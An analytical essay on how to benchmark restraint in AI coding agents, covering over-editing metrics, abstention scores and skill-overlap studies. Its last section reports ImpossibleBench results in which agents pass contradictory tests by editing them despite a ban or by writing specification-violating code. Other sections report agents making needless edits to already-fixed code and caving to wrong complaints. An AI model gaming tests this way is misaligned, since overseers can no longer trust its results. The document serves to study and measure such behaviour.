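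An agent that repeats Ponytail's example will submit the browser's field and fail, while one that applies the rule will go on to the next step and look for a calendar among the project's installed dependencies. If there is none, it has to install or build one. It writes more code than the agent that failed, so a benchmark that counts only lines would favour the failed agent, and the scoring has to check first that the form works.

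If the request requires only that guests cannot book a taken night, the agent can use the browser's date field and reject unavailable dates when the guest submits the form. That solution is correct, and probably the best one under a rule to write little code. To rule it out, the request has to require that the calendar show guests which nights are unavailable.

Two easier versions of the form make the result clearer:

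| Request | Browser's field enough? | Agent that repeats the example | Agent that applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests may arrive on any day | Yes | Bare field, passes | Bare field, passes |
| Guests may arrive only on Saturdays | Yes, with a seven-day interval starting on a Saturday | Bare field, fails | Field with two settings, passes |
| The calendar shows taken nights as unavailable | No | Bare field, fails | Longer solution, passes |

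The Saturday version detects the opposite mistake, where an agent stops using the browser's date field whenever a request looks unusual. Such an agent would pass the version with taken nights but would build an unnecessary calendar for Saturdays.

The tester should run the version with taken nights under three conditions: no ruleset, the full ruleset, and the ruleset without the date example. If the agent fails mainly with the full ruleset, the example misled it. If it fails about equally often with both rulesets but passes without one, the ruleset's general pressure to write little code is the more likely cause. If it fails under all three conditions, it probably doesn't know the field's limits, so the task provides no information about overlap.

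Passing with the full ruleset is good for users, but it doesn't rule out overlap in the benchmark. The agent may take the answer from the example when that answer fits the task and look for another when it doesn't. The saving on an ordinary date picker could then still depend on the example, and only the deletion test would show whether it does.

### When a template overrides the request

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of public skills, includes a case where an example in a skill overrode the request. The task was to add four workflows (automated jobs that GitHub runs for a project) to a folder called `ci/`. The skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of workflow, but the template's first line placed it in `.github/workflows/`. Without the skill, Claude Code with the Haiku 4.5 model put the files in the right folder and passed all 16 checks.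 With the skill, it put them under `.github/workflows/` and failed 14.

The agent made the same mistake on two of the skill's other nine tasks, and these three tasks account for the skill's whole loss of 22.8 points with Haiku. Han and colleagues ran each task only once per arm, so any one failure could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain three failures that all reproduce the template's folder. The same skill changed the score by at most about 2 points in the three other combinations of model and harness. A near-miss task such as the booking form may therefore produce this mistake in one model but not another.

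Han and colleagues report 118 pairs of runs in which the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. The checker found the file missing or misplaced in 39 of the runs with the skill and in none of those without it. This comparison favours the runs without the skill, because a run with a missing file would rarely score high enough to be the better one in such a pair. A fair comparison would also count missing files in the pairs where the skill raised the score.

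The first version of *SWE-Skills-Bench*, from March 2026, paired 49 skills with about 565 task instances in real code repositories, and 39 of the skills didn't improve the pass rate. The revised version, from October, has 98 skills with ten tasks each. Han and colleagues ran all 980 tasks with and without the relevant skill in four combinations of model and harness, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. With the skill, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

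A sign-flip test on each skill's ten tasks found four helpful skills, two harmful ones and 92 with no significant effect. At a 5% threshold, 98 skills with no effect would produce about five significant results by chance, so finding six is weak evidence by itself. The largest gain and the largest loss, about 17 points each, are more credible because they were in the same direction in all four combinations.

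The tasks in SWE-Skills-Bench overlap with the skills by design. Han and colleagues gave a language model the full text of each skill and asked it to write tasks on the skill's subject without revealing the skill's methods. The benchmark therefore tests skills on the kind of situation they were written for, but the average gain was tiny, so this degree of overlap doesn't guarantee a better score. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks don't represent the normal mix of engineering requests.

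No arm removes part of a skill, so the scores can't show whether a gain came from an answer or from general advice. The run records provide some clues. The most helpful skill teaches Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. As in the `Counter` example, the skill supplies the tool that solves the task. Deleting the library's name from the skill while keeping the advice about settings would show how much of the 17.7-point gain depends on the name.

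A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41 points, mainly because the agent installed the project's dependencies and ran its tests on all ten tasks, compared with four without the skill. These steps don't reveal the answer to any particular task. The other combinations of model and harness already took them and gained little or nothing from the skill. Similarly, an example that contributes nothing with one model may matter with another, so the deletion test has to use the same model and harness as the benchmark result it is checking.

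### Skills tested beyond the tasks that shaped them

The tasks in SWE-Skills-Bench came from the skills. In *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes the skills from an agent's attempts at tasks. The benchmark has 180 tasks in 30 families, each centred on one procedure. The model writes and revises a skill while the agent attempts three learning tasks, and Lei and colleagues then freeze the skill and test it on three new tasks. One hides the need for the procedure inside a broader request, one offers a misleading shortcut, and one requires the agent to combine several skills.

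In a family about failed web requests, for example, the learning tasks teach the agent to wait and try again when a server is overloaded or temporarily unavailable. In the task with the misleading shortcut, the request fails because a login token has expired. As with the booking form, the familiar solution no longer works, and the agent has to renew the token.

Lei and colleagues tested the frozen skill both on new tasks and again on the learning tasks that had shaped it. The table averages the changes they report for ten models, in percentage points relative to the same model without a skill. "Skill from experience" is the version the model revised after failed attempts. For comparison, a model also wrote skills from only a short description of the task family, before any agent had attempted a task.

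| Tasks | Skill from experience | Skill from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks, run again | +4.0 | not run |
| Changed context | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Misleading shortcut | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| Combined skills | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Skills from experience raised success on their own learning tasks by 4.0 points and lowered it on the new tasks by 2.6 points on average. The 6.6-point gap is a difference-in-differences in which the tester deletes the whole skill instead of one example. One would expect this gap if the skills had partly stored solutions to the learning tasks. But the new tasks are also harder in specific ways, which may explain some of it. New tasks as straightforward as the learning tasks would have made a cleaner comparison.

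Skills written from a description contain nothing from the learning tasks, yet they lowered scores on tests with misleading shortcuts at least as much as skills drawn from those tasks. This makes it doubtful that the loss came from agents repeating what had worked before. General advice such as "retry when the server reports an error" was apparently enough to mislead them. Without this comparison, a reader could easily have blamed the learning tasks. The averages are also imprecise, since each type of test has only 30 tasks and a single task moves one model's score by 3.3 points.

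SkillEvolBench measures whether agents succeed, not how much code they write, so it can't show whether an instruction to write less carries over to new requests. It does give a reason not to remove every example that overlaps with a benchmark, because details from old tasks can help with new ones. In another arm, agents received condensed records of attempts at the family's learning tasks, full of task-specific details, in place of a skill. They solved 37.6% of the new tasks, compared with 34.7% for agents with no help and about 32% for agents with skills from experience, which were general procedures that a model had extracted from the same attempts.

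## How restraint in code is measured

A test of restraint has to measure unnecessary work as well as whether the agent succeeds. Unnecessary work is any code, edit or action that the request doesn't need or allow. It includes over-building and over-editing (changing existing code when the request didn't require it). Each of the usual measures misses some of this work, so a ruleset can look good by one measure and useless by another.

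### Counting lines

Most advertised savings, including Ponytail's, are measured in lines of code. A tester can count every line the agent writes, including lines it later replaces, or compare the files before and after the run and count the lines that differ. If an agent writes 300 lines, deletes them and writes 10 others, the first method gives 310 and the second gives 10. The first count is closer to the cost of the run, while the second is closer to the amount of code a reviewer has to read.

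Both counts depend on layout. A list of the twelve months can take up one line or twelve, so an instruction to write one-liners can lower the count without simplifying anything. Running the same automatic formatter on both arms before counting removes most of this effect. Both counts also depend on where the agent puts its code. JetBrains' counter, for example, missed scripts that the agent ran without saving. A tester who subtracts deleted lines from added ones will record zero when an agent replaces 50 working lines with 50 different ones, even though someone has to review the whole change.

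A plain line count also gives a test the same weight as a needless wrapper class. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared the patches (finished sets of changes) of 18 models with those of the human developers on SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. The 2.33 figure is also unfair to the agents, because it counts the tests they wrote but not the tests the developers wrote.

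The agents' extra tests were worth having. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the finished code of 271 tasks. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. A ruleset that discouraged tests would lower the line count but lose this protection.

### Excess over a known smallest fix

A tester who knows the smallest correct change can count anything beyond it as excess. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) created test cases with a known smallest change from 400 Python functions in BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with reference solutions. They planted one or two small bugs in each function, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and kept the function only if the bugs made it fail its tests. The smallest repair is to reverse the planted bugs. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none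 affects more than two lines.

Let C be the function with the bug, G the correct original and M the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the function has 100 tokens and the bug is one wrong token, so d(G, C) is 0.01. A model that fixes the bug and replaces 30 other tokens has a distance of 0.31 and an excess of 0.30. The scale compresses large additions. A model that fixes the bug and adds 300 tokens has a distance of 301/400, or 0.75, and one that adds 900 has a distance of only 0.90.

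Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and settings. Their standard prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function," and a second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The table shows six of the models, all with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Passed, standard prompt | Excess | Passed, with added clause | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 92.0% | 0.03 |
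| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

GPT-5.5 repaired more functions than DeepSeek V3.2 but also made slightly larger edits, so a high pass rate doesn't imply restraint. On one task with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and inserted 60. The new lines checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve, none of which the tests required. Among 530 passing repairs with a very high excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task from scratch instead of correcting the existing solution, and many did both.

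The added clause lowered the excess in all 50 combinations, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. The standard prompt may exaggerate the models' usual behaviour, because the word "complete" encourages additions. The wording of the restraint also mattered. Qwen3-14B's excess was 0.123 with the standard prompt, 0.074 with the added clause, and 0.035 when the prompt asked for the smallest possible patch.

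Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess 95% of the time. But a large excess doesn't always mean over-editing. In a separate check of 100 high-excess repairs, a reviewer judged 79 to contain unnecessary edits and 17 to be valid alternative fixes, with 4 unclear.

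A short patch can still make code harder to follow, so Zhu and colleagues also measured cognitive complexity, a score that rises with each branch or loop, and rises faster when they are nested. They subtracted the correct original's score from that of the model's version. This difference captures a needless chain of conditions but not forty added lines that run one after another. Among pairs where the scores differed and the developers had a preference, the developers found the lower-scoring version easier to review 73% of the time. Added complexity can also rise while the excess falls. With reasoning switched off, the added clause lowered GPT-5.4's excess from 0.33 to 0.29 but raised its added complexity from 1.56 to 1.72.

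*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs, but scores the repair with two numbers:

precision = necessary changed lines / all changed lines

recall = bugs fixed / bugs planted

If a model changes ten lines to fix a program's two one-line bugs, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The benchmark allows up to two extra lines per one-line bug if the model's fix needs them. When prompted to make minimal edits, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often (76.1% and 75.7%), but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%, respectively. Precision would probably be higher on ordinary bugs, because the benchmark excludes 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly.

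Recall can be misleading when a model rewrites the whole program. GPT-5.1-Codex had a recall of 71.7%, below its pass rate, although a program that passes its tests should have no planted bugs left. The benchmark checks each fix by putting the model's nearby edits into a program where the other bugs are already fixed. A fragment of a rewrite may not work in that program.

### Undoing one edit at a time

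For a real bug report, nobody knows the smallest possible fix. Goel and colleagues therefore started from the agent's finished patch. They split it into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. A patch's score is

N = needed blocks / all blocks

In one example, a function should return nothing when it receives an empty date but reports an error instead. The agent's patch contains the fix, a type check, a renamed variable and a line that writes to a log. Of these four changes, only the fix makes the test fail when undone, so N is 1/4.

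Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. By this measure, agents over-edited no more than people did. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% for the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, the figures were 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

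Small patches inflate these averages. A patch with a single code block always scores 100%, because undoing the block brings the bug back. Pooling all the blocks from SWE-bench Verified instead shows roughly a quarter of the agents' code and a third of the developers' code to be unneeded.

A third of the developers' code is unlikely to have been waste. The tests probably just don't exercise it. Goel and colleagues therefore had a model write small programs that called three versions of the changed code: the patch with a block, the patch without it, and the developer's version. Under this stricter rule, even if the tests passed without a block, it still counted as needed if the developer's version behaved like the patch with the block. Only 3% of the developers' blocks remained unneeded, and the agents' average score went from 2.3 points above the developers' to 4.5 points below. But the rule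 favours developers, since it uses their code as the standard. When a block counted as needed if removing it changed behaviour at all, the agents were ahead again, by 0.8 points. The study therefore doesn't show whether agents or developers over-edit more.

Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while making the fix and 11% while revising it. Debugging steps produced only 154 blocks, or 4%, although the researchers had predicted that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. Of the blocks tested for their effect, 89% changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error. Replaying runs only up to the point where the agent's own tests first passed barely improved the patches, because most of the unneeded code was already there.

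Models with similar success rates left very different amounts of unneeded code. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per solved task and Claude left 0.34.

Undoing one block at a time can give the wrong answer when blocks depend on each other. If an agent adds a useless function in one block and calls it in another, deleting the function makes the call fail, so the function counts as needed. If two blocks each prevent the same error, the tests still pass when either one is undone, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

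The removal test is also poor at detecting over-building, because it checks whether the patch works without an edit, not whether a shorter edit would have worked. Goel and colleagues treat a new file as one block, so a 335-line date picker in its own file would count as a single needed block, even if the browser's date field would do. The same limitation may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A rewritten function can have a large excess in Zhu and colleagues' test and still be a single block without which the tests fail. Zhu and colleagues also required models to return the whole function in a single reply, which makes rewriting easier than it is for an agent that edits files in place.

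### What the tests leave unchecked

Tests determine which repairs count in the excess measure and which edits were necessary in the removal measure. Both measures are unreliable if the tests check only the requested change. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) reports this problem in an audit of CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, two benchmarks in which a model changes existing code according to a person's written instruction.

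EDIT-Bench takes its 108 problems from developers' real requests and has a median of four tests per problem. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur could run 91 of the problems with a working solution. In 39 of those 91, the tests executed less than three quarters of the edited lines. For 59% of these 39 problems, the tests would not have detected a change outside the requested area. This percentage is approximate because a language model made most of the judgements. One task is to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model that also changed the sizes of the network's filters would pass.

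CanItEdit uses a stricter measure. Its tests run nearly every line of the reference solutions, and it counts a changed line as excess code if the tests never execute it. But a test can execute a line that it doesn't need in order to pass. In Goel and colleagues' example, the test would execute the needless type check but would also pass without it.

A benchmark of restraint needs tests for behaviour that an edit should leave unchanged. In one EDIT-Bench task, the user asks for a new method that saves a table, and 5 of the 12 best models also deleted the existing method that prints it. A test that calls the old method after the edit catches this mistake, whereas scoring by line count would reward it.

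### Why doing nothing can win

The next table shows the measures for four invented responses to the same bug, one wrong token in a 10-line, 100-token function. The third response adds a separate six-line check with two conditions. The fourth replaces 60 tokens without making the function longer or more complex.

| Response | Tests pass | Lines changed | Excess | Added complexity | Unneeded blocks |
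|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bug in place | No | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | none to test |
| Change the wrong token | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Fix it and add the check | Yes | 7 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Rewrite the function | Yes | 9 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Added complexity and unneeded blocks do not distinguish the rewrite from the ideal fix. Lines changed and excess do, but the agent that left the bug in place gets the best score on both. Any benchmark that only rewards less code would give a perfect score to an agent that never changes anything.

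Testers usually address this by measuring size only when the result is correct, but this can still favour an agent that succeeds only on easy tasks. Zhu and colleagues, who measured size this way, trained a small model on examples of minimal repairs and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of bugs. Its repairs had an average excess of −0.008, slightly better than the reference repairs, but it fixed only 45.8% of the bugs. A version trained by trial and error had an excess of 0.050 and fixed 78.2%. Testers should therefore publish the pass rate next to the size and, when comparing two arms, measure size on the tasks that both passed.

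A single formula can combine size and success, but it has to set how much one counts against the other. In their trial-and-error training, Zhu and colleagues gave a passing repair 0.1 − E points, where E is its excess, and a failed repair −0.2. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure. GPT-5.4's passing repairs had an average excess of 0.39 with the standard prompt, so they would have averaged −0.29 under this formula, less than if the model had left every bug unfixed. The formula worked for training, but it would be a bad way to rank agents.

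Measuring size only on correct results also isn't enough to test whether an agent leaves code alone when it should. The benchmark needs both tasks that require a change and tasks that don't. An agent that always abstains, meaning it submits no meaningful code change, would fail every task if all of them required a change and get a perfect score if none did.

### A two-sided score

Let A_c be the rate of correct abstention, the share of tasks needing no change on which the agent abstains. Let A_w be the rate of wrong abstention, the share of tasks needing a change on which it also abstains. The two-sided score is

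S = A_c − A_w

An agent that always abstains has an abstention rate of 100% on both kinds of task, and one that always edits has a rate of 0% on both, so both score zero. An agent that abstains at random on 30% of all tasks also scores zero. To score above zero, an agent has to abstain more often when no change is needed than when one is. A perfect agent scores 100 points. Statisticians use the same formula, called Youden's index, to assess medical tests, and a test that calls every patient ill or every patient healthy also scores zero.

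The tester has to decide what counts as a change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) ignores edits to comments, documentation and tests in its benchmark, FixedBench, so adding a test to confirm that a bug is gone doesn't count as a change.

Two agents with the same score can make opposite mistakes. In this invented comparison, an error is either an edit where none was needed or an abstention where a change was needed:

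| Agent | Correct abstention | Wrong abstention | Score | Errors if 10% of requests need no change | Errors if 90% need no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 95% | 45% | 50 | 41% | 9% |
| Eager | 55% | 5% | 50 | 9% | 41% |

A developer whose requests nearly always need a change should choose the eager agent. A team that uses an agent to sort through old bug reports, most of which somebody has already fixed, should choose the reluctant one. Neither can tell from a score of 50 which agent is which. With both rates, each can calculate the expected share of errors for their own mix of requests. If u is the share of requests that need no change, it is

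u × (1 − A_c) + (1 − u) × A_w

Even this gives both errors equal weight, though an ignored security bug may be far worse than a needless edit. Users need to know both error rates to apply their own weights.

The score can also hide the effect of a ruleset. If an instruction to leave working code alone raises both rates by 20 points, S doesn't change, even though the agent behaves very differently. Publishing only the rate of correct abstention would be worse, because the instruction would look like a clear success.

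*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) shows why the second rate matters. When users wrongly complained about working code, ordinary agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of the complaints, depending on the model. On one model, agents given rules to stand firm left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. The paper's own method, which makes the agent record the claims it has tested before it replies, reduced unnecessary edits to between 23% and 50%. The agent still attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports, though that is a very small sample. A test with only mistaken complaints couldn't have revealed the problem with the stand-firm rules.

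Small samples affect the two-sided score more than either rate alone, because the uncertainties of both rates add up. With n_c tasks that need no change and n_w that do, the standard error is

SE = √(A_c(1 − A_c)/n_c + A_w(1 − A_w)/n_w)

With 50 tasks of each kind and rates of 80% and 20%, the difference between the rates has a standard error of 8 points, so the score of 60 has a margin of error of about 16 points. Using 200 tasks of each kind would halve that margin.

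The score depends only on whether the agent edits the code, not on the quality or size of the edit. An agent that edits the code for every real bug has a wrong-abstention rate of zero, even if each edit breaks something else. An agent that adds one needless line to working code scores the same as one that rewrites the file. The tester should therefore publish both abstention rates, the pass rate on tasks that need a change, and the size of the edits in each group of tasks.

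## Test cases in which restraint has a cost

A benchmark can test restraint properly only if restraint sometimes leads to a worse result for the agent. On some tasks, an agent that does too little gets the wrong answer because it leaves a bug half repaired or omits a check that the program needs. On others, holding back is right but still lowers the agent's score. For example, if a faulty test accepts only wrong code, an honest agent has to fail it. Evaluators can use the first kind of task to identify agents that write little out of habit, and the second to identify agents that will break the rules to pass.

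### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

Bug reports often stay open after the bug has been fixed, because somebody fixed it while working on something else or because two users reported the same fault. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all reports. An agent working unsupervised through open reports should notice when a bug is already fixed, report this and leave the code alone.

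FixedBench tests restraint on 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Gloaguen and colleagues applied the human-written fix to each project and then gave the agent the original bug report. A model that memorised the fix in training has no advantage, because the right response is to submit no fix.

In the main test, the agent could easily recognise that the fix had already been made, because it could run the code in a working environment and the fix was the latest entry in the project's version history. The five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, still made unneeded edits in 35 to 65% of the tasks.

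Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the steps in Sonnet 4.6's runs to find out what the agent did differently when it abstained. The agent had looked at the version history in 64% of the runs that ended in abstention and 31% of those that ended in an edit. It had tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49% and 30%, respectively. In a quarter of the runs that ended in an edit, the agent had stated that the bug was already fixed and then changed the code. In 87% of these runs, it changed code unrelated to the bug report. The labels are approximate, since about one in five disagreed with a human reader's.

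Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions. The table shows how often two of the models correctly abstained, with margins of error between 4 and 7 points.

| Prompt | Instructions added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the code to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
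| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling models to reproduce the bug didn't help by itself, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone about equally often with "reproduce" (79.5%) and with "abstain or fix" (81.0%), but its abstention rate was 15 points higher with the second prompt. Permission to stop seems to explain the difference, since an agent told to reproduce a bug and then fix it has no instruction for when there is nothing to fix.

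Extra reasoning had little effect on GPT-5.4 mini, which abstained on 61.5% of the tasks at its lowest effort setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. In the main experiment, it abstained on 60.5% at the highest setting, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

Correct abstention under the plain bug report rose somewhat when the project contained clearer evidence, a passing test for the reported bug, reaching 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the version history and left the agent to set up the environment itself, the rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. The "abstain or fix" prompt still raised them to 72.9% and 85.0% under those conditions.

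The prompt didn't make the agents worse at repairing bugs that nobody had touched. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, Sonnet 4.6's repair rate went from 72.0% with the plain bug report to 72.5% with "abstain or fix", and GPT-5.4 mini's went from 60.8% to 65.5%. Neither change exceeds the margin of error. A developer who saw only the results on fixed and untouched code would have good reason to adopt the prompt.

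### Bugs that somebody has half fixed

For a third version of the tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the repairs and kept 150 attempts that failed the tests. They applied each failed attempt to the project and gave the agent the same bug report as before. The code looks as though somebody has dealt with the bug, but it still needs work, so abstaining is wrong.

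The table gives the two-sided scores, correct abstention minus wrong abstention:

| Model and prompt | Correct abstention, fixed code | Wrong abstention, partly fixed code | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | −5.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 81.3% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 93.6% | −5.1 |

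All four scores are below zero, the score an agent would get by editing every time. Both models left the broken code alone more often than the working code.

The prompt raised the scores by 4.9 and 11.7 points, but these gains overstate how much it helped the agents tell fixed code from partly fixed code. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of editing fell by 71% on fixed code, from 39.5% to 11.5%, and by 72% on partly fixed code, from 22.7% to 6.4%. The prompt therefore suppressed needed and unneeded edits in about the same proportion, and the score rose only because there were more unneeded edits to suppress. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, with reductions of 44% on fixed code and 36% on partly fixed code. If we treat the runs as independent, the gain in its score has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so this improvement may be chance.

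The absolute scores should be treated with caution, because the two samples differ in difficulty as well as in the state of the code. GPT-5 nano had failed the 150 partly fixed tasks, so they are harder than average. On the original versions of these tasks, Sonnet 4.6 repaired only 27.3% and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. An agent may overlook a remaining fault in a hard task that it would have noticed in an easy one. This matters less for the comparison between prompts, since both were tested on the same tasks.

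Some of the wrong abstentions may also come from agents following the prompt's instruction to change nothing if the bug "is not present (anymore)". A failed repair can fix the example in the bug report but miss a related case that only the tests check. An agent that runs the example, finds that it works and stops is following that instruction, even though the related case is still broken.

The "abstain or fix" prompt overlaps with the test tasks in the same way that examples in a ruleset do. It describes the situation in all 200 fixed tasks and gives the right response. GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstention rate of 88.5% shows that it can follow an instruction written for such tasks, but is little evidence of whether it can judge if code needs changing. Its results on the partly fixed tasks, which the prompt doesn't describe, suggest that it can't.

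An earlier test by the same group, described on the blog of ETH SRI, a research lab at ETH Zurich, showed the same pattern on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from less well-known projects. An instruction to abstain if the bug was gone raised GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstention from 24% to 77%. With the same instruction, on code where an earlier repair had failed, Sonnet 4.6 submitted no change in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%. These percentages aren't comparable with FixedBench's because the tasks were different. In one run, GLM-5 found that an earlier change had fixed the reported bug, then changed an unrelated part of the program to fix a bug that didn't exist.

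### Short code that works until the input is bad

An agent can also do too little by leaving out code that seldom runs. Suppose a user wants a script that adds up the amounts in a data file. This line is enough for a clean file:

`total = sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in rows)`

If one amount is blank, the line of code stops with an error and the user gets no total. A longer version would skip the blank row and list it for the user to correct. If a benchmark tests only clean files, both versions pass and the shorter one ranks higher.

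The Ponytail project tested for this in a separate set of safety checks, on which the "YAGNI + one-liners" prompt scored five points below Ponytail's perfect score. InfoQ reports that, according to the project's README, the short prompt drops a safety guard that Ponytail keeps. The gap may come from one guard on one task, and the project wrote both the ruleset and the checks. Even so, the result shows why such checks are needed, since the short prompt looked slightly better than Ponytail on cost and time alone.

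JetBrains' 80 pairs of runs can't confirm or refute the safety claim. JetBrains points out that SkillsBench's automatic graders check whether the agent completed the task, not whether its code validates input or resists attack. On task completion, Ponytail lowered the score on 9 tasks, raised it on 6 and left 65 unchanged. If it had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would occur about 61% of the time. JetBrains estimates that detecting a 5-point drop would take several hundred pairs.

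Functional tests can miss many security flaws. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5, the same combination JetBrains used. It passed 82.6% of the functional tests but only 19.6% of the security tests. The best combination Endor Labs mentions, Cursor with Claude Fable 5, reached 29% on security. Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits from low figures, but the gap between the functional and security results is too wide for that to explain much of it.

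A security score this low also makes it hard to measure what a ruleset removes, because an agent can drop only the guards it would otherwise have written. If the plain agent writes secure code on 19.6% of tasks and a ruleset makes the code insecure on a quarter of those, the score falls by just 4.9 points. To test whether an instruction to write less code makes the code less safe, a tester should therefore choose tasks on which the plain agent usually includes the guard. The choice should be based on one batch of runs and the effect measured on another, so that lucky runs by the plain agent don't count against the ruleset.

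Judges who read the code can notice missing guards that the tests don't exercise. In the 12-task comparison by kuldeepb19, two judges scored programs written with and without Ponytail from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. They saw the two versions only as folders A and B. Ponytail's shorter code scored about one point lower on average. Readability scores were nearly equal, but scores for robustness and readiness for production were much lower with Ponytail.

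The loss was smallest on front-end tasks. On data and command-line tasks, Ponytail lost points for missing edge cases. On a task that only involved tidying existing code, both agents gave the same one-line answer.

The 24 judgments cover only 12 pairs of programs, so one or two bad results could account for much of the average. The blinding was also incomplete, because relabelling the folders hides which agent wrote the code but not which version is longer. A judge who mistakes length for thoroughness would give the shorter version a lower score even if it handled every case. The bugs the judges listed are better evidence than the scores, because a tester could check each one by running both programs on the same input.

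This result does not contradict JetBrains' test, which found no difference. The two tests used different tasks and models, and an unhandled edge case lowers an automatic score only if the grader tests that case. A ruleset against over-building may well leave the main function intact but weaken the program's handling of unusual input, where users notice problems last.

### Tests that an honest agent has to fail

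An agent that shows restraint scores lower when the tests reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct solutions, so this can happen unintentionally in real benchmarks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates tests that reward the wrong behaviour.

One benchmark uses programming tasks whose tests have been altered to contradict the specification. If the specification implies that a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test might require 5. In another version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The prompt includes instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests unchanged. An agent that follows these instructions can't pass, so every pass is a violation, and the pass rate is a "cheating rate" that should ideally be zero.

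One set of 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and another of 349 came from SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original human fix nor an empty change would pass, and discarded the few altered tests that either one passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On the short problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite the ban, and others wrote code that passed the tests without doing what the specification required. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods.

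Those results come from the strictest instructions that Zhong and colleagues tried. Every prompt on the short problems forbade changing the tests. The strictest also told the agent that if it found a faulty test, it should stop and explain the fault instead of changing its code to pass the test. The next table shows the cheating rates on tasks whose tests contradict each other.

| Tasks | Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions |
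|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

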